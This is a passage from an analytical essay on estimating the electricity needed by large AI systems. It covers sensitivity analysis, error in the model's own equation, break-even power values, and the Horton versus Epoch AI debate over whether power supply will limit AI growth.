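| Input | Index for the logarithm of power | First-order index in watts | Total-order index in watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 67% | 0.3% | Almost 100% |
| Computation per copy | 30% | Under 0.001% | 99.5% |
| Efficiency | 3% | Under 0.001% | 38% |
| Overheads | Under 1% | Under 0.001% | 1% |

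When power is measured in watts, nearly all the variance comes from rare cases in which several inputs are extreme at once, so no single input explains much of it alone. The total-order indices add up to far more than 100 per cent because each interaction adds to the index of every input involved.

Researchers in other fields have seen milder versions of this. *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019), a study of nanoparticle production, found that taking logarithms reduced the interactions so much that the two kinds of index almost agreed, but it warns that results for the logarithm don't always carry over to the original quantity. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a study of groundwater, also uses logarithms because its output varies so widely. Sensitivity analysis of an energy estimate that spans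 several powers of ten should use them too, and the write-up should state this.

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that Sobol indices can be read as shares that add up to 100 per cent only if the inputs are independent. If the number of copies and the computation per copy have a correlation of −0.5, the first-order index for computation per copy falls from 30 to 3 per cent. Computation per copy still matters, but learning that it is higher now also leads us to expect fewer copies, and the two effects nearly cancel.

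Shapley effects, an idea borrowed from game theory, handle this better. We imagine learning the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average the variance that each input explains when we learn it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) describes the result as an average percentage of explained variance that includes both correlations and interactions. In this example, copies account for 73 per cent of the variance, computation for 22 per cent and efficiency for 5 per cent.

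### Errors in the equation itself

All of these methods assume that the equation is right and only the inputs are uncertain. But Stiefel and Coggan invite suggestions for new terms as well as new values, and a new term can change the answer as much as any input. For example, their equation makes a group's ability proportional to its size. If ability grew with the square root of the group's size instead, matching eight billion people would take as much computation as about 89,000 brains, and with the revised inputs the power would fall from 5 × 10^13 W to 600 MW. We have no particular reason to choose a square root. But an analyst would not find this possibility by varying G within its uncertainty, because the world's population is well known.

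Published simulations usually leave out this kind of uncertainty. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), for instance, draws 5,000 sets of values for inputs such as construction dates and PUE, but keeps the same methods for calculating each data centre's electricity use. Widening the input ranges doesn't reliably compensate. According to *Nonparametric Stochastic Subspaces via the Bootstrap Method for Characterizing Model Error* (2025), treating an error in a model's form as uncertainty about its inputs can make predictions biased and overconfident.

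Garland and Heneghan use a better method for one part of their model. They compared its predictions of how fast chips generate text with 13 measurements they hadn't used to adjust it, and 12 of the predictions were within a factor of two. They then added a random error of about the same size, roughly a factor of 1.6, to their energy estimates. This accounts for mistakes in the speed calculation, whatever their cause, but not for mistakes in their assumptions about how people will use AI in 2030, because nobody can test those yet.

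Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more general point about calculated probabilities. A calculation gives the chance of an outcome only if the argument behind it is sound, and the argument may contain a flaw in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. The full probability is

P(outcome) = P(outcome if sound) × P(sound) + P(outcome if flawed) × P(flawed)

This matters most when the calculated probability is tiny. In the running example as first specified, where only efficiency and overheads are uncertain, the calculated chance of needing more than 100 GW is less than one in a hundred trillion. That number isn't credible, because the equation itself could be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the equation has a serious flaw, and a 1 per cent chance that, if it does, the true requirement is above 100 GW. The real chance is then about one in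 10,000, essentially all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

The one per cent figure may understate the error from the equation. Stiefel and Coggan got a division wrong by a factor of four, Sharma counted cooling twice, and Ho and colleagues left out a square in their printed range.

The best way to address uncertainty about a model's structure is to estimate the same quantity with different equations. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) says that comparing whole models is almost the only general tool for this, because testing a different structure usually means rewriting the mathematics. We already have what we need to make such a comparison for a million copies.

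| Equation | Power for a million copies |
|---|---|
| Count the model's operations | 440 MW |
| Treat each copy as one brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.2 GW |
| Treat each copy as one brain, using the cheapest simulation of simple neurons | 50 TW |
| Treat each copy as one brain, using the Blue Brain simulation | 7.8 × 10^19 W |

The highest figure is more than 10^11 times the lowest, whereas the 90 per cent range from varying all four inputs of the first equation covered a factor of about a million. The first two results are within a factor of five of each other, and their estimates of computation come from separate evidence, one from the design of language models and the other mostly from neuroscience. But both results use the same efficiency, so their agreement doesn't test that value.

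Averaging the four results would be a mistake, because the Blue Brain figure is so much larger than the others that the average would be a quarter of it, however little we trusted that simulation. Operation counting deserves the most weight for this fleet because it uses the fleet's actual specification and comes reasonably close to measurements of existing systems.

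## When does a large figure show that a system cannot be built?

To show that a system needs too much power to be built, we need to know how much power is available, at what date, and what share of it the system could have. Suppose a system needs 100 GW. The world's data centres together averaged 55 GW in 2025, so no operator could have run it then. But they may average 114 GW by 2030, and 100 GW is only about 8 per cent of what American power stations can generate.

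Stiefel and Coggan compare the power requirement of one machine with total American generating capacity. They give no date for the capacity figure, and they treat the output of every power station in the country as available to that machine.

Some figures are so large that the date and the allocation don't matter. With the arithmetic corrected, the Erasi equation gives 1.9 × 10^24 W for a machine that surpasses all of humanity. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so a machine that released this much would keep the planet's surface at about 16,000 °C, nearly three times as hot as the surface of the Sun. Building more power stations would not solve this problem. But the conclusion depends on the inputs, and changing two of them brought the figure down to 5 × 10^13 W. A large figure rules out a system only if it exceeds every possible supply by a larger factor than the equation's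 plausible error.

### How much power is there?

The 55 GW average for data centres is the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025 spread over the year. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises its projection for 2030 from 950 to about 1,000 TWh. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) projects that demand will quadruple by 2035, to 7 per cent of the world's electricity.

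| Quantity | Power |
|---|---|
| World energy supply from all sources, 2025 | 19 TW on average |
| World electricity use, 2025 (28,200 TWh) | 3.2 TW on average |
| US generating capacity | About 1.2 TW at most |
| World data centres, 2030 (projected) | 114 GW on average |
| World data centres, 2025 | 55 GW on average |
| Largest single training run, 2030 (projected) | 4 to 16 GW |
| Largest AI site, May 2026 | 1.1 GW |
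| Running example | 0.44 GW |

The figure for world electricity comes from Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

Capacity is what all the power stations could generate at once. Their average output is much lower, because solar farms stop at night and many gas plants run only when demand is high. Horton (2026) points out in *AI is going to run out of power* that 500 GW of data centres would need more electricity in a year than all American customers now buy. Average American consumption is therefore below 500 GW, which is about 40 per cent of capacity, and a machine that runs day and night couldn't count on the full 1.2 TW.

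The projection for training runs comes from EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the American electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI. It combines three trends:

growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

Epoch AI expects that each year training computation will keep growing four- to fivefold, leading chips will become 40 per cent more efficient, and training runs will get 10 to 20 per cent longer. With the middle values, the power required grows each year by a factor of 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) = 2.8. The published forecast is a factor of 2.2 to 2.9.

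Figures for 2026 fit the forecast so far. Our World in Data reports an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest in Epoch AI's database. At the running example's efficiency of 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, the training would take 580 GWh, or an average of 270 MW over 90 days. The largest runs drew just over 100 MW when the forecast came out in August 2025, so a year of growth at the forecast rate would give roughly 220 to 290 MW. This is a weak check because we assumed both the efficiency and the 90 days.

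The largest AI site in May 2026 was Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, at 1.1 GW, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by November SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had more computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since 2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven. If both rates are right, computation per watt at the record-holding sites has improved by about 43 per cent a year, close to the 40 per cent for leading chips.

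### Working backwards from the supply

Instead of calculating a requirement and comparing it with a supply, we can start with the supply and calculate how large an input could be before the power ran out. This is the input's break-even value. For the Erasi equation's inefficiency factor f it is

f = supply ÷ (12 W × G × s)

With a supply of 1.2 × 10^12 W and a margin s of 3, f can be at most about 4 if the system must match eight billion brains, so computers would have to be within a factor of about four of the brain's efficiency. If the system must match only one brain, f can be as high as 3 × 10^10.

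We can also express the break-even value without the 12 W, as a power allowance for each brain-equivalent. The allowance is 50 W each for eight billion brains and 400 GW for a single brain. Of the brain simulations described earlier, Blue Brain (78 TW) and Fugaku (about 10 TW) would exceed 400 GW, while IBM's (120 GW) and the most efficient one (about 50 MW) would need less.

At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain-equivalent running on today's chips draws 2.2 kW. With the threefold margin, all American capacity would support 1.8 × 10^8 brain-equivalents, or one for about 2 per cent of humanity. Supporting one for every person would require chips 44 times as efficient. That improvement is within Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips, and would take 13 years if efficiency rose by 34 per cent a year, or 33 years at 12 per cent.

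Break-even values are often more useful than the forecast because the estimator needs to know less to use them. Forecasting the power needed to surpass one person requires a value for the brain's computation, and estimates range from 10^13 FLOP/s to more than 10^23. For the break-even calculation, the estimator only has to judge whether the value is above or below 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave a 5 per cent probability that it is above 10^21. Someone who can't choose between 10^14 and 10^20 can still be fairly confident that enough power exists, even though those two values give forecasts that differ by a factor of a million.

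For eight billion brains, the break-even value is about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s each, which is inside the disputed range. Carlsmith's probabilities give roughly a one-in-five chance that this is enough to match a brain. Settling whether the system could be built would therefore take evidence on whether a brain's work requires more computation than this.

These answers can depend on how much capacity goes to AI. If AI got 5 per cent of American capacity instead of all of it, the available power would fall from 400 GW to 20 GW. That would be too little for a simulation like IBM's, but still enough for about nine million brain-equivalents at 2.2 kW each.

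We can do the same for the running example. Suppose its owner has a single 1 GW site, slightly smaller than New Carlisle. In the table, we change one input at a time.

| Input | Assumed value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 million | 2.3 million |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 100 | 230 |
| Active parameters | 10^12 | 2.3 × 10^12 |
| Sustained efficiency, FLOP per joule | 4.5 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 |
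| New tokens read for each token written | 0 | 1.3 |

The last row is the worrying one because, even with stored results, the median GitHub Copilot request described earlier makes the model read 20 new tokens for every one it writes. A fleet of coding agents would need far more than 1 GW, even if all the other inputs were exactly right.

Each break-even value also assumes that the other inputs are right. If the number of copies and the model's size both turned out 60 per cent higher than planned, the fleet would need 1.1 GW, even though neither had reached its break-even value.

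### The Cognitive Kardashev Scale

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by whether they command the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Sharma calculates how much computing each could sustain:

C = f × P × η

In this formula, C is the computation in FLOP/s, P is the civilisation's total power, η is the efficiency in FLOP per joule, and f is the fraction of power that goes to computing. This f is unrelated to the f in the Erasi equation.

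Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 W. At Sharma's efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule, using all of it for computing would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. Sharma assumes 10^16 FLOP/s for a brain, so this is two billion brain-equivalents, and 1 per cent of the power would support 20 million. A civilisation with 10^16 W, Sharma's figure for a whole planet, could sustain 500 times as much computing as all of humanity's current power would. Sharma concludes that physical capacity doesn't limit machine cognition today, and that the amount of energy people allocate to it matters more.

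The figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s is more than today's power stations could support. It assumes 2 × 10^13 W, which includes fuel as well as electricity, but Sharma's η is the computation per joule of electricity. World electricity use averages 3.2 TW. At 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, all of that electricity would support 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, about one-fourteenth of the original figure. Building more power stations could close part of the gap, though burning the fuel would waste roughly half its energy.

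Sharma's double counting of cooling changes the estimate of what data centres could do in 2024 by a factor of only 1.3. It doesn't affect the 2 × 10^25 figure, because that calculation leaves out PUE.

Sharma gives a joint uncertainty of 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in either direction for the counts of brain-equivalents. We can test this by setting Sharma's inputs to the ends of their stated ranges.

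| Input | Range | Orders of magnitude either side of the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's computation, as first stated | 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.0 |
| Brain's computation, in the discussion of sensitivity | 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s | 1.5 |
| Share of data-centre computing used for AI | 5 to 30 per cent | 0.4 |
| PUE | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.07 |

The narrower brain range gives a total of 1.5 and the wider one gives 2.0, so the band matches the inputs. But the band is off centre, because Sharma keeps 10^16 as the best guess for the brain after widening the range, which no longer has 10^16 in the middle. With every input at its extreme, the true count could be about 30 times higher than Sharma's or nearly 300 times lower.

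The band also leaves out uncertainty about efficiency, even though Sharma's efficiency figure is twice the running example's. Carlsmith assigns a probability of only about 35 per cent to the range between 10^15 and 10^18 FLOP/s, so most of the disagreement about the brain lies outside even the wider range. AI's share of data-centre computing isn't in the main table because f already covers it.

Sharma's own numbers do not support the paper's conclusion, which it describes as robust, that the world's computers already supply "tens of millions" of brain-equivalents. The paper's highest estimate of AI computing in 2024 is 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which is 11 million brain-equivalents at the lowest value for the brain and about one million at the central value.

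Sharma's calculation for training is more useful for judging feasibility. If the largest run keeps growing by a factor of 3.5 a year from 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026, it will reach 2.4 × 10^31 FLOP in 2035. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the run would use 6,700 TWh, and finishing it in 90 days would take 3.1 TW, about equal to the world's electricity use. If efficiency improves by 34 per cent a year until then, the run would need about 220 GW, nearly a fifth of American capacity. Efficiency has to improve much faster than it has, or training runs have to stop growing at this rate.

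### Ways round a shortfall

When a system needs more power than is available, its owner can often change it to use less. Suppose the fleet in the running example had only 100 MW instead of the 440 MW it needs. About 230,000 copies could run at full speed, or all one million could run at 23 tokens a second, which is still seven times as fast as a person talks. Either way, a day's work would take 4.4 days. A research project could tolerate that delay, but a service with impatient customers would fail.

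Training is even easier to spread over a longer period. A run with 400 training tokens per parameter that needs nearly 700 MW to finish in 90 days would take about 20 months on 100 MW.

Few developers would accept that, because they may finish sooner by waiting for the technology to improve. Suppose the energy needed for a job falls by a factor of r every year. If the job would take T years when started now, each day of delay shortens it by about T × ln r days. Waiting therefore brings the finish date forward if T is more than 1 ÷ ln r. If only chips improve, at 34 per cent a year, the threshold is 3.4 years, so a 20-month run should start now. But if better training methods also cut the computation tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, r is 13.4 and the threshold falls below five months. The developer would then finish sooner by waiting about a year and doing a much shorter run.

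This assumes that the developer wants a fixed level of ability and can replace all the chips at once, but it fits what Epoch AI reports. Training runs used to lengthen by 26 to 50 per cent a year, and many now last more than 100 days. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow because methods are improving so quickly that developers want short cycles.

Developers can also split the work between sites. The running example's copies work independently, so 20 sites of 22 MW each would work as well as one large site. Training is harder to split because the chips have to exchange updates constantly, but Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10 GW training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they split training this way, which suggests that splitting a run has drawbacks.

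None of these options lowers the largest Erasi figure, 1.9 × 10^24 W, to a feasible level. That figure is twelve orders of magnitude above American generating capacity, and slowing the system down a thousandfold cuts the requirement by only three.

### What runs short before energy does

A country can have plenty of electricity and still be unable to deliver a gigawatt to a single site. More than 2,500 GW of projects, including wind farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections around the world, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that grids could connect up to 1,600 GW of these projects in the near term with better equipment and more flexible rules. For example, a data centre might get its connection sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is short.

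National averages don't show how concentrated the demand is. EPRI projects that by 2030 data centres could use more than 20 per cent of the electricity in seven more American states, including Oregon, Iowa and Arizona.

Peak power is also a problem. According to the IEA, the load of an AI data centre can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated power within a second, so a site that generates its own electricity from gas has to build 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than its power demand. The running example, with a demand of 440 MW, would need 570 to 750 MW of generators.

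Chips may run short before any of this. The running example needs 220,000 B200s, which do as much arithmetic as about 500,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that companies had received the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s by late 2025, so the example would use about 3 per cent of that supply. Using all 1.2 TW of American capacity would require 90 times that supply. The fast memory that these chips need is also scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

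Money is another constraint. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle site cost $35 billion for 1.1 GW, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the running example would cost $14 billion to build. Its electricity would cost $270 million a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that used all of American generating capacity would cost $38 trillion. Horton puts the industry's current spending on data centres at $800 billion a year, and at that rate the data centre would take 48 years to build, even if its electricity were free.

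### Will power constrain AI soon?

Horton, who spent eight years in the British government's energy department, thinks power supply will limit AI's growth. American AI data centres had 5 GW of power capacity in 2025 and should have 50 GW by 2030. Growth at the same rate would take them to 500 GW by 2035. Large gas turbines now often take more than five years to arrive, as do the high-voltage transformers that every gigawatt-scale site needs. Horton cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 GW of campuses due in 2026 was under construction.

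Optimists reply that developers can avoid the grid by using solar panels and batteries, which factories can make quickly. Horton accepts this for sites of around 100 MW, but a gigawatt-scale private network needs the same custom-built transformers as the public grid. Manufacturers are wary of expanding because they did so during an earlier boom and demand then dried up. American companies added more than 200 GW of power plants between 2000 and 2005, after which the transformer maker ABB closed factories and laid off staff.

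The IEA's latest outlook gives Horton some support. It counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 GW. Morales (2026) identifies power grids rather than chips as the real bottleneck in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Earlier in the year, the IEA said that bottlenecks made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely.

Epoch AI argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Its best evidence is that developers can finish gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less (Epoch AI, 2025), and that the record for a single site has kept doubling every ten months. Developers can also afford expensive power. If electricity costs $270 million a year at a site worth $14 billion, the owner can pay three times the normal price for power and still spend far less on it than on chips. That is why so many developers are willing to install expensive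 gas turbines of their own. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas power at data centres by 2030.

Horton's figure for 2035 also depends on a doubtful starting point. The original projection assumed that half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States. With Epoch AI's later estimate of 30 GW worldwide, the American figure for 2025 would be 15 GW instead of 5 GW. If capacity grew from 15 GW to 50 GW by 2030 and then continued at the same rate, it would reach about 170 GW in 2035. But the higher starting point may mean that the projection of 50 GW for 2030 is too low, which would support Horton's case.

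The two sides disagree less than it seems. A rich company can get a gigawatt by outbidding other buyers for turbines and transformers, but outbidding doesn't increase the supply of equipment, so individual sites can go up on time while total capacity grows more slowly than companies planned. On the evidence from 2026, Epoch AI is probably right about the next couple of years, but Horton's argument is stronger for the 2030s. Another tenfold increase from 50 GW would mean adding 450 GW in five years, more than double what the United States added in its last building boom, and companies would have to order much of the equipment before they knew whether they would need it.
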